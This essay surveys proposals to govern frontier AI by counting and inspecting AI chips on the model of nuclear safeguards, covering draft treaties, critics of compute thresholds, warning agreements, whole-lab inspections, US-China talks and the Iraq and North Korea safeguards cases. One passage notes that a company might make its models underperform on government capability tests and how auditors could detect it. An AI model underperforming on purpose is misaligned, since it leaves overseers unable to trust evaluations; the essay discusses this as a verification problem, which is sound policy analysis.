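Baker followed in April 2023 with a detailed account of how inspectors could keep the directory complete. He set out a hypothetical treaty on AI chips whose methods mostly had close equivalents in nuclear arms control. He did so to show that reliable accounting for chips was possible, not to recommend that governments adopt the treaty.

Each state in the treaty would tell an international organisation how many cutting-edge AI chips it had, where they were, and what they could do. It would also declare the machines that made them. Each chip would carry a unique identifier and any other features the treaty required, such as a secure log. States would have to keep the chips in declared factories, data centres and storage sites, or in facilities that destroyed old chips, except for limited periods in transit.

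The organisation's inspectors would look mainly for large numbers of chips in undeclared places and large numbers of declared chips without the required features. A few missing chips would not count as a serious violation, because a few chips could not support a large training run. The IAEA accepts a similar margin when it plans its inspections around significant quantities.

Baker works through the ways in which a state might cheat and suggests several checks against each. The main ones are:

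| Method of cheating | Possible checks |
|---|---|
| A factory reports fewer chips than it makes | Instruments on the machines, records of the materials it buys, permanent monitoring at its exits |
| A state builds a secret factory | Satellites and other intelligence, sales records of equipment suppliers, inspections of suspect sites |
| An owner removes chips from a declared site | Random checks that numbered chips are still there, cameras |
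| An owner pretends to destroy old chips | Inspectors and cameras at the destruction site |
| A state runs a secret data centre | Satellites, records of equipment purchases, inspections of suspect sites |
| An owner hides extra chips in a declared data centre | Counts in server rooms, checks of the building's layout, searches of items leaving during an inspection |
| An owner tampers with a chip's required features | Examination of randomly chosen chips, cameras |

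This design is strong because a state hiding chips has to get past more than one set of checks. Even if it took chips out of a factory without recording them, it would still need a building, electricity and other equipment to use them in large numbers, and inspectors could look for those too. Searches at the doors are meant to keep a data centre from moving undeclared chips from room to room ahead of the inspectors, much as the IAEA takes precautions against borrowed plutonium.

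Governments would also have to accept safeguards on compute, and Baker argues from the nuclear record that they might. Nearly every state has told the IAEA where its nuclear energy facilities are. The United States and the Soviet Union disclosed the locations of their missile bases to each other. Under New START, a later treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. Data centre owners would also worry about exposing secrets, and similar compromises might be possible.

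He roughly estimates that chip inspections would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards inspections or less, including the disruption to the sites. The estimate covers only rules on very large-scale AI development in data centres, and he assumes that ordinary consumer chips would not provide a way around them. Manufacturing the extra chip features and running the checks would cost more.

His optimism depends on engineers developing a secure and affordable way to inspect chips without revealing what is on them, and on governments starting with a limited system that they could strengthen later. The IAEA's inspections grew this way, from research reactors in the early 1960s to all declared nuclear material and then, from the 1990s, to the search for secret facilities. However, chips would continue to spread while the system was incomplete.

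### Bringing the chips under inspection

A more demanding proposal appeared in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI that is much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. It came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that regards such systems as a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, enforce that limit by controlling the chips, and restrict some AI research.

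The United States and China would lead the coalition and hold the first seats on its Executive Council. A technical body would coordinate verification, but each country would also keep its own means of checking, since neither would trust the other's word. Coalition members would track new chips from the factory. They would find chips already in use through compulsory reporting, intelligence, electricity records, whistleblower tips and inspections of suspect sites.

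Under the treaty, owners could not keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inside the monitored facilities, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. They would mainly check whether the chips were running existing models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would eventually reduce the need for inspectors.

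The 16-chip limit is the closest equivalent in these proposals to a significant quantity. Running at 40% of top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a group that stayed within the limit could do only a modest amount of training. The treaty uses the chip inventory to cap training compute at unmonitored sites, where nobody could count the FLOP directly.

Scher and colleagues argue for including old chips because the danger comes from the absolute number of chips outside the system. Some proposals concentrate on new production because it will soon outnumber the existing stock, but a large hidden stock would be just as useful to a violator if the monitored stock were ten times bigger. The IAEA's significant quantities are absolute amounts for the same reason.

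They also doubt that governments could rely on voluntary registration or remote checks. Each side would assume the other was hiding chips, and an owner could refuse to install new firmware. Inspectors would have to know where a chip was before they could trust any mechanism on it. The 2023 schemes could leave a chip wherever its owner had declared it. The main change in the 2025 draft is that it brings all but the smallest groups of chips into places where inspectors can stay with them.

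A violation could be a group of chips above the limit outside a monitored facility, or forbidden training inside one. The coalition would respond first with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then disrupt the violator's AI development by other means. Nuclear safeguards, by comparison, leave enforcement to the Security Council and individual governments. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and propose reaching the treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

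The proposed treaty would still leave a great deal of computing power in existence. If a state expelled the inspectors, it could begin a forbidden run almost at once on chips it already had. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen the delay to a decade or more, but the world would lose the use of existing AI systems. Scher and colleagues choose to keep the chips and rely on inspectors to raise the alarm and on governments to act quickly. A state that already has centrifuges and leaves the NPT presents much the same problem.

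The 16-chip limit also assumes that separate small groups of chips cannot easily work together. If a developer could train one model across a hundred groups of 16, it would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 18 days. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that recent advances in training methods could let developers do frontier-scale work on scattered hardware and so avoid rules written for large data centres. A regime based on chips would therefore need ways to detect a training run spread over many small sites, as well as to find large sites.

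## The case that compute is the wrong foundation

Training spread over many small sites is a practical problem that better detection might solve. Other critics think the nuclear model is wrong for AI even if every count is accurate. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations respond to AI company leaders, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had cited the IAEA as a model. Kahn and Horowitz argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, that it has no input as easy to control as plutonium, and that its strategic value grows gradually, whereas a first bomb changes a state's position at once.

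Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and defends the comparison against critics who say the two fields are too different. She finds that it gives researchers useful concepts, warns them of past failures and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and that none of this requires the fields to be closely similar. Copying a nuclear policy directly, however, would require close similarity. A compute count modelled on material accountancy comes close to direct copying, so its supporters have to address the differences that critics point to.

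### Too many peaceful uses

Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and nuclear technology matters in international politics mainly because of weapons. AI has uses across the economy, and Kahn and Horowitz expect the most common to be commercial applications or, in the armed forces, tasks such as decision support. They take seriously the worry that AI could help an unskilled person make a weapon of mass destruction, but say nobody yet knows whether the risk is real. They add that more physics PhDs would also make such weapons easier to acquire, yet governments do not regulate degrees as they regulate weapons.

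If critics of compute accounting are right, a chip inventory would mostly list chips used for harmless work. Plutonium has few peaceful uses, so inspectors have good reason to worry when 8 kg of it is missing. A thousand missing chips, however, might be used to recommend films or design drugs. Inspectors would have to inspect a large part of the economy to look for a few dangerous projects.

But uranium has peaceful uses too, so having many uses does not by itself make compute unsuitable for accounting. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) argues that hard lines separate peaceful from military nuclear work, because only bomb-makers need to enrich uranium to bomb grade or reprocess plutonium. It says there is no such line between helpful and harmful AI, since a system that helps chemists find a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. The nuclear line is less clear than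 the paper suggests. Japan has separated plutonium to make reactor fuel, and a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The IAEA lets states reprocess plutonium and enrich uranium under safeguards.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) better explain when peaceful uses get in the way of arms control. They compared 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely the armed forces and the economy use each technology. If the two uses look alike, inspectors need close access, which exposes many other secrets when the technology is widely used.

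| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: states agreed limits with few obstacles | Warships, aircraft: states agreed limits but kept inspections light or did without them |
| Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, space technology since 1970: almost no agreements |

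Nuclear technology was hard to police, but inspecting it revealed little about anything else. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal nuclear know-how, but raised no security concerns about anything beyond the civil nuclear programme.

The argument from generality therefore also needs the premise that inspectors could not tell permitted from forbidden computing without learning much that governments and companies have good reason to hide. Vaynman and Volpe do not settle whether this is true of AI chips, because they left components such as microprocessors out of their comparison. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, places large AI clusters between the easy and the hard cases. A cluster is a visible industrial installation, but it may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes at once, and a monitor could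 learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power. Defenders reply that a compute limit restricts only the scale of training, so inspectors would not have to judge the purpose of every job.

### Who controls the supply

Kahn and Horowitz think governments can control nothing in AI the way they control plutonium and enriched uranium. Chips come closest, and Kahn and Horowitz acknowledge that TSMC, ASML and Nvidia dominate the supply. But they point to reports of large-scale smuggling into China, and they expect Chinese companies, which have strong economic reasons to catch up, to do so eventually. Developers are also learning to do more with less compute, and a finished model is software that its owner can copy.

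Critics describe the non-proliferation regime, centered on the IAEA, as "essentially an export cartel". A cartel works only while its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. On this view, a compute regime would fail as other countries learned to make good chips. Even if its inspectors kept excellent records, those records would cover a shrinking share of the world's computing power.

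Scarcity matters more to export controls, such as those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, than to IAEA safeguards. An accounting system needs producers to take part and very little material to go unrecorded. NPT members without nuclear weapons must declare the material they make as well as what they import, so safeguards still apply to a country that can supply itself. Similarly, a strong Chinese chip industry would weaken American export controls, but inspectors could count Chinese chips too if China joined the regime. Smuggling is a more serious problem for compute accounting than domestic production, because it puts chips in places that no register records.

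Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, add an objection about detection. Bomb materials produce distinctive signatures, and inspectors can expose secret work from tiny traces. AI is mainly software, which Afina and Lewis consider difficult or impossible to contain, especially when developers publish their models. They accept that training can take supercomputers and heavy investment, but do not discuss whether inspectors could track the hardware, which is how compute proposals try to avoid the problem. Their objection is strongest after training, when the dangerous product is a file. Klyman and Piliero think that governments can control who has enough compute to build the most advanced models, but that preventing the misuse or spread of a finished model would be next to impossible.

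*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends compute accounting by arguing that chip production is still more concentrated than the trade in nuclear goods.

### No equivalent of the first bomb

Even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position. Kahn and Horowitz cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a sign of how much acquiring a first weapon matters. They compare AI instead with aircraft carriers, machine guns and electricity, where a state's advantage depends on how good its version is.

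The IAEA's significant quantity makes sense because a state's capability changes sharply once it has enough material for a bomb. If the value of AI rises smoothly with performance, no amount of compute marks a similar change. A model trained with slightly less than 10^26 FLOP would be almost as useful as one trained with slightly more, so any threshold in a treaty would be partly arbitrary. It would also be harder to define "timely" detection, because there would be no single moment after which a warning came too late.

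Governments do limit quantities of this kind. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the tonnage of battleships and of aircraft carriers, one of Kahn and Horowitz's own examples. A speed limit is useful even though driving just above it is almost the same as driving just below it. Such limits work if a tonne or a kilometre per hour means roughly the same thing from one year to the next. The continuous value of AI would defeat a compute limit only if what a FLOP means also changed substantially over time.

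Kahn and Horowitz concede that superintelligence, which they call an ambiguous and unproven concept, could bring back the all-or-nothing effect by giving its creator a lasting lead. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty for this possibility, and defenders reply that a limit only has to stop developers well short of it. Daley points out that if a lead in AI could become permanent, the country in front would have little reason to accept monitoring, because warning its rivals would weaken its advantage. Governments would therefore find it hard to agree in the case where compute most resembles fissile material.

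### Compute as a measure of risk

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that a FLOP has no stable meaning. She criticises the thresholds of 10^26 FLOP in American policy and 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act, above which developers face extra scrutiny. She found no justification in either policy for choosing that number over a larger or smaller one. When she wrote, no model in use had reached the American threshold.

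Hooker's basic objection is that FLOP measures the work that went into a model, not the result. If two developers use the same compute and only one adds safety training, the two models look equally risky by that measure. Small models have also improved quickly. The best scores on a public leaderboard for models with 13 billion weights or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years, and Meta's Llama-3, with 8 billion weights, easily beat the 180-billion-weight Falcon. These comparisons are by size, which is only a rough guide to training compute because a small model can train on far more data. But she attributes much of the gain to better data and training methods. A FLOP count captures neither these nor what users add later, such as search tools or more computation for each answer.

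Hooker doubts that anyone can reliably predict which abilities appear at which scale, as a regulator might try to do when choosing a sensible threshold. The scaling laws that might guide such predictions are often based on fewer than 100 models. Coding ability has risen fairly regularly across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have been much more erratic.

Hooker also finds the rules for counting FLOP incomplete. Some models have many specialised parts but use only a few for any one question, and the rules did not make clear whether to count them all. Developers can continue training a model that someone else has published, which makes the total hard to trace. A developer could also avoid the lower American threshold for biological models by keeping biological data just under half of the training data, and would then face the general threshold, which was a thousand times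 higher. One biological model had already exceeded the lower threshold by a factor of six, but in her view it did not clearly pose more risk than earlier ones.

If Hooker is right, inspectors could measure a training run perfectly and still not know whether it had produced anything dangerous. This objection most damages proposals that use compute to decide what is forbidden. Even *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which supports compute thresholds for some purposes, calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and opposes using it to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Scher and colleagues' proposed ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would use it that way. Defenses such as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) reply that a threshold should serve as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. The worry has lasted, and *Hardware-Level Governance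 of AI Compute* (2026) describes falling compute requirements as the most widely discussed structural threat to this kind of governance.

Hooker would keep compute as one measure among several. Regulators would rank models on an index of risk and examine the top 5% to 10% each year, much as the European Union sets its poverty line at 60% of median income so that the line rises with incomes. This could work for a national regulator with limited staff, but it would be awkward in a treaty. A developer could not know before a run whether the model would fall in the top group, because the ranking would depend on everyone else's models. The ranking would also select the same share of models whether or not any of them was dangerous. Hooker wants governments to say which risks they are trying to prevent, and treaty-makers would need to do the same. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be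 best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argues that states act together only after they agree that a threat is credible and what it consists of.

### One point of control

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, published in April 2026 by the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, warns against relying on chips alone, arguing that "any single point of control will be circumvented". Smugglers move chips through third countries, and developers who cannot get the best hardware find other ways to improve their models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitive model at far lower cost than its American rivals, although export controls had limited the compute available to Chinese firms. Smaller models also become more valuable as businesses adopt them for particular tasks.

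Export controls fail when a forbidden buyer gets the chips, but compute accounting can still work if inspectors find out where the chips went. DeepSeek's example is a bigger problem for compute accounting, because a developer that needs less compute can stay under a limit without hiding anything.

Defenders reply that their proposals, such as Baker's hypothetical treaty, already combine several independent checks. But these all check the same count of chips, so they would not help if that count stopped being a good guide to danger. Chatham House wants layers that control different things: compute thresholds for training, limits on who can query a model and at what scale, and checks on who is using advanced systems through the cloud. It accepts compute as one layer, but not as the only foundation.

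### Regulators and standards bodies

Kahn and Horowitz would rather adapt existing institutions than build an AI inspectorate. National and international rules already cover most areas where people might use AI, from consumer products and bank loans to weapons testing. The examples they would follow are the US Food and Drug Administration, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Telecommunication Union and the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. These help people use widely available technologies safely, and do not depend on keeping the technologies from most of the world. In civil aviation, governments agree common standards through ICAO, and national authorities apply them to aircraft and airlines.

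A system modeled on drug approval would put the burden of proof on the developer. Afina and Lewis suggest that companies release AI products in stages, with audits and an assessment of direct and indirect risks. They also want an international agency to gather evidence, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, and see promise in how the International Telecommunication Union regularly revises its rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large AI developers as companies instead of regulating particular models or uses.

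These approaches suit harms that come from products on the market, such as bad medical advice or unfair lending decisions. A regulator can test the product for its intended use without knowing how many chips the developer owns. The approaches are less helpful against a government that trains a dangerous model in secret. Drug regulators usually learn about a new medicine because the company applies for permission to sell it, and a secret state project would not apply. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives another reason for doubt, arguing that aviation regulators can calculate risk from past accidents and known types of failure, whereas advanced AI is too new and opaque for that.

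Klyman and Piliero come closer to the safeguards problem, because they want states to limit their own behaviour. Their models include the Outer Space Treaty, which holds governments responsible for what their companies do, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other notice of dangerous manoeuvres. They suggest that governments could notify each other before starting large training runs. The parties would need to agree on what counts as large, and compute is the obvious measure. To check that nobody had left out a run, they would also need an inventory of chips or an account of training compute.

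## The case for compute as a temporary or partial foundation

Researchers have looked for a smaller role for compute than plutonium has in nuclear safeguards. For example, a requirement to report large training runs would rely on compute without prohibiting any amount of it. Some researchers expect compute controls to weaken and want to use them to delay dangerous capabilities while they still work. Others would measure compute only to warn governments, or would inspect AI companies directly and count chips to check for hidden projects.

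### Buying time

Sastry and colleagues defend compute governance, but they expect many of its controls to weaken. The controls work best when a capability takes a lot of compute, when that compute is expensive, and when a developer needs a large data centre to supply it. Better algorithms, cheaper chips and new ways of splitting a training run between sites are gradually weakening all three conditions. They therefore suggest that controls may affect when a capability becomes widely available, and to whom, but not whether it does.

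A simplified calculation shows how long the delay might last. Let *R* be the compute that a dangerous capability needs when a developer first achieves it, and *U* the largest training run that anyone could carry out beyond the reach of the controls. Suppose better algorithms divide the requirement by *a* each year, and cheaper chips multiply the uncontrolled runs by *h*. The delay in years is then

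T = ln(R / U) / ln(a × h)

If *R* is 10^26 FLOP, *U* is 10^24 FLOP, *h* is 1.4 (a doubling every two years) and *a* is assumed to be 3, the delay is about 3.2 years. If the controls missed enough hardware for runs of 10^25 FLOP, the delay would fall to 1.6 years. A ten-year delay would require *R* to be about 1.7 million times *U*. If *a* and *h* both stayed at 1, the delay would never end. Plutonium is much closer to that case because its significant quantity has not changed.

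Sastry and colleagues want governments to use the delay to build defences. Leading developers could study a new capability before others had it. If a new model could find flaws in widely used software, for example, its developer could help companies repair them before anyone else trained a similar model. This works only if the defence can be built before the capability spreads. Companies can repair some software in days, but protecting a population against a new disease could take years. Sastry and colleagues list the balance between attack and defence as an open research question, and the case for buying time is weak wherever attackers keep the advantage.

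Governments could try to prolong the delay by lowering the compute limit as algorithms improved. Sastry and colleagues propose reviewing such limits at least once a year, but also excluding consumer hardware, partly to protect privacy and avoid concentrating power. They accept that people will eventually be able to reach some risky capabilities with computing power that nobody oversees. Annual revision would be routine for a national regulator but much harder in a treaty, where every change to the limit could reopen negotiations.

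### Warning instead of prohibition

In an August 2026 article in the American defence and foreign policy publication War on the Rocks, Daley describes a possible warning agreement between the United States and China. Under it, each country would declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of compute on covered chips. These runs would be legal if the developer declared them and accepted monitoring. Daley uses the agreement as a test case for verification problems and does not claim that the two governments are ready to sign it.

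AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would keep the records, and national law would require that any later change to them leave a trace. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive a narrow set of the records and compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. If the comparison suggested an undeclared run, the secretariat would request managed access, an inspection with agreed limits on what the inspectors could see. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

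A warning agreement can tolerate more error in measuring compute than a ban can. A developer using 15,000 H100-class chips for 200 days could do at most 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the chips averaged 30% of their top speed, the total would be 7.8 × 10^25, and at 50% it would be 1.3 × 10^26. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the dates could not tell whether the run had passed 10^26, and so could not tell a lawful project from a treaty violation under a ban at that level. A warning agreement would require developers to declare such runs, so a cautious developer could give notice and go ahead.

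Missing a run would also do less damage under a warning agreement than under a ban. A state that obeys a ban holds back its own AI development, so a rival's secret run could leave it far behind. Under a warning agreement, the state would keep developing its own models and lose only the advance notice. The rival would have less reason to cheat, because it could do the same run openly.

The secretariat would have less time to detect a discrepancy. A large cluster could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month, so if the secretariat took two months to notice one, the model would already exist.

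The agreement would still forbid undeclared runs, and the two governments would have to decide how much doubt they could accept. Daley compares this with the early 1963 talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States was asking for seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but each inspection was also an opportunity to spy. Both numbers reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, rather than technical calculations. The treaty that the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections.

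An AI agreement could similarly leave out whatever inspectors found too hard to verify, such as training runs spread over many small sites, but that would give developers a reason to train that way. Daley's worries about secrecy and about a country that expects a permanent lead would apply too.

### Inspecting the companies

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing the development of automated AI research. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Choussat and Khoja argue that a slowdown could begin without waiting for new monitoring technology. The United States and China could place human inspectors inside each other's main AI companies, an approach they call whole-lab inspection. Many other people who favour a slowdown think it would have to wait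 for technology that can monitor chips without exposing secrets.

The inspectors would have read-only access to staff messages, work logs, code and records of how the company used its chips. They could question employees, examine the hardware, and use AI systems to search the company's files for possible violations. Choussat and Khoja argue that companies already collect most of this information for their own purposes.

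Inspectors with this access could enforce rules that can't be written as limits on FLOPs. Choussat and Khoja are most worried about AI systems that design more capable successors with little human involvement. Inspectors could examine a company's largest computing jobs to check whether they served that purpose. They could also prevent AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, from starting training runs, and limit how long the agents worked without supervision.

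Inspectors could apply different rules to post-training, the later stages that improve a model's particular skills. They might let a company train a model to resist misuse but not to write better code. Hooker's objection that FLOP counts can't be used to tell a safer model from a more dangerous one would be much weaker, because inspectors would examine the training itself.

Choussat and Khoja compare the inspectors they propose with the Americans and Russians who counted warheads at each other's bases. But covers hid the design of those warheads, whereas inspectors in an AI company could read much of a model's design. Choussat and Khoja reply that states can already steal this information through spies and cyber-attacks. Governments may still be reluctant to hand it over.

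*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes domestic rules on how companies divide their compute. A company might have to use at least 70% to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making its models more capable. Auditors with extensive internal access would check that the customers were genuine and that the company was not training on data from serving them.

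Auditors would struggle to separate safety research from research that makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of work done with the safety share of their compute, with some exceptions. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay for the compute and give the benefits to its competitors. The required share might start at 5% and rise if the policy worked. If penalties were harsh, interviewing whistleblowers and giving them legal protection might be enough to enforce the division without auditors.

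These rules don't depend on a fixed relation between FLOP and danger. The government would test companies' models, including those not yet on sale, and adjust the shares if capabilities rose too quickly. A company might make its models underperform on the tests, but the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this, partly by training the models further on the tested tasks to see what they could really do.

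Another option would bar companies from using a model for AI research until, for example, nine months after its training ended. Auditors would need to recognise AI research and check the model's age, but would not have to measure compute.

### How much chip counting each approach needs

None of these approaches relies on compute as heavily as nuclear safeguards rely on plutonium, but each requires some knowledge of who has the chips.

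| Approach | What it needs from a chip inventory | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying dangerous capabilities | A count that finds most large stocks | A count of consumer hardware, or a limit that lasts for decades |
| Warning of large runs | Numbers and owners of chips, to compare with declarations | Exact FLOP totals, or a judgement of each run's purpose |
| Whole-lab inspection | Enough records of chip production and sales to reveal a large hidden project | A FLOP threshold, or monitoring devices on the chips |
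| Fixed shares of compute | A full count of the chips each company owns or rents | A count of other countries' chips, if the rule is domestic |

Inspectors inside known companies cannot see a project that no company has declared. Choussat and Khoja propose making the leading chip producers hand over their production and sales records, and comparing these with the compute in declared projects. Satellite images and electricity data would provide a further check. The comparison could be fairly rough, since it would only need to find a hidden project large enough to compete with the inspected companies.

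A rule limiting the share of a company's chips used for one purpose leaves less room for counting errors. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips and may use 5,000 of them to make its models more capable. If it secretly rents another 5,000 for this work, it doubles the number of chips doing it, although its declared total is only about 5% too low. Auditors might discover the extra chips from payments or staff messages, which an inspector counting machines in a data centre would not see.

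The share rule also sets no absolute limit. In a year, 5,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would perform about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company with a million H100s could perform ten times as much within the same 5%. The AI Futures Project argues that domestic rules would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. That effect would shrink as Chinese developers relied more on their own research. An international version of the rule would require a count of both countries' chips.

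### What the United States and China have agreed

By early December 2026, governments had gone much less far than any of these proposals. The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, the White House announced that the dialogue would continue and that the two countries would open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.)

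US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda on 10 November. He expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in control of the technology, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported more generally that Xi had called for AI to stay under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The American broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included the military understanding.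 Neither government had publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them.

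None of these published accounts mentions counting chips, recording training compute or declaring training runs. The incident channel comes closest to a warning system, but its stated purpose is to report serious incidents, whereas Daley's agreement would give notice before a large run began. The planned exchange on testing concerns what models can do, regardless of the compute used to train them.

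Washington is acting alone in trying to control China's access to chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including those on chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply. A joint inventory would therefore need China's records of its domestic chips as well as American records of exports. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

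Company audits have made some progress within the United States. In September Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed a pledge with the Trump administration to strengthen their internal oversight. According to a White House statement issued after a meeting on 3 December and quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the companies committed to hire an external auditor by the end of December to monitor the security of their models, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. As Sputnik reports it, the pledge does not require companies to show how they divide their compute or to admit foreign inspectors.

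## Did counting material make nuclear safeguards work?

Supporters and critics of compute accounting both tend to assume that the nuclear regime depends on material accountancy. Iraq, North Korea, South Africa and Iran test that assumption, because in each the IAEA had to judge whether a declaration was true and complete. These are hard cases, and they probably make accountancy look weaker than it is, because a state that considered diverting declared material and decided against it would leave no trace of that decision.

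### Iraq: an accurate account of the wrong places

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. Its most sensitive declared material was highly enriched uranium in fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Inspectors visited about twice a year and found the fuel where Iraq had said it would be.

During the 1980s Iraq built a second, undeclared programme. It relied mainly on electromagnetic separation, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and that most specialists considered obsolete. A magnet bends a beam of uranium atoms, and the lighter uranium-235 curves slightly more sharply, so a collector can catch it separately. Iraq also worked on centrifuges and bomb design. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter.

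Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War exposed the programme. In April 1991 the Security Council gave the IAEA the right to search anywhere in the country. An Iraqi defector described the separation plants to American officials, and American intelligence photographs showed where Iraq was moving the equipment. In June inspectors photographed lorries carrying away the huge magnets while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Samples wiped from surfaces and equipment contained uranium whose mix of isotopes did not match anything Iraq had declared. In September inspectors found documents on weapon design.

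The inspectors accounted for nearly all the declared material. The main exception was a few grams of plutonium that Iraq had secretly separated at Tuwaitha. But in 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq had begun a crash plan to extract the highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded fuel. The bombing of January 1991 interrupted the plan. Accountancy would have revealed the missing fuel at the next inspection, though perhaps months after its removal. The full story became known only in 1995, when a senior Iraqi official defected.

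Counting material did constrain Iraq, which spent about a decade and a great deal of money on a secret route before it turned to the uranium that inspectors were checking. But counting could not reveal the secret route.

### North Korea: evidence in the plutonium

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992. In its opening declaration, the government reported separating plutonium only once, in 1990, when it recovered about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and waste, and took wipes from the plant's glove boxes.

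Their analysis relied on radioactive decay. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 every 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount in a sample indicates how long ago someone separated the plutonium. Ignoring the much slower decay of americium, the number of americium atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241 after *t* years is

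r = e^(λt) − 1, where λ = ln 2 / 14.3 ≈ 0.0485 per year

| Year of separation | Approximate age in 1992 | Americium-241 per 100 atoms of plutonium-241 |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 1 year | 5 |
| 1990 | 2 years | 10 |
| 1989 | 3 years | 16 |

The agency found signs of separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, whereas a single separation would have left samples of one age. The isotopes in the waste also did not match those in the plutonium that North Korea had presented, which suggested that more plutonium existed.

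The samples could not show how much more. It might have been grams or kilograms, and American intelligence agencies later thought it could be enough for one or two bombs. American satellite photographs showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared waste from reprocessing, and in February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect them. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. In April the Board reported North Korea to the Security Council.

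Inspectors lost another source of evidence in 1994. They wanted to measure selected fuel rods as they came out of North Korea's reactor, because a rod's radioactivity shows how long it has been inside. They could then have worked out whether the operators had secretly replaced the fuel in earlier years. The operators unloaded the reactor without keeping track of where each rod had been, which made this impossible.

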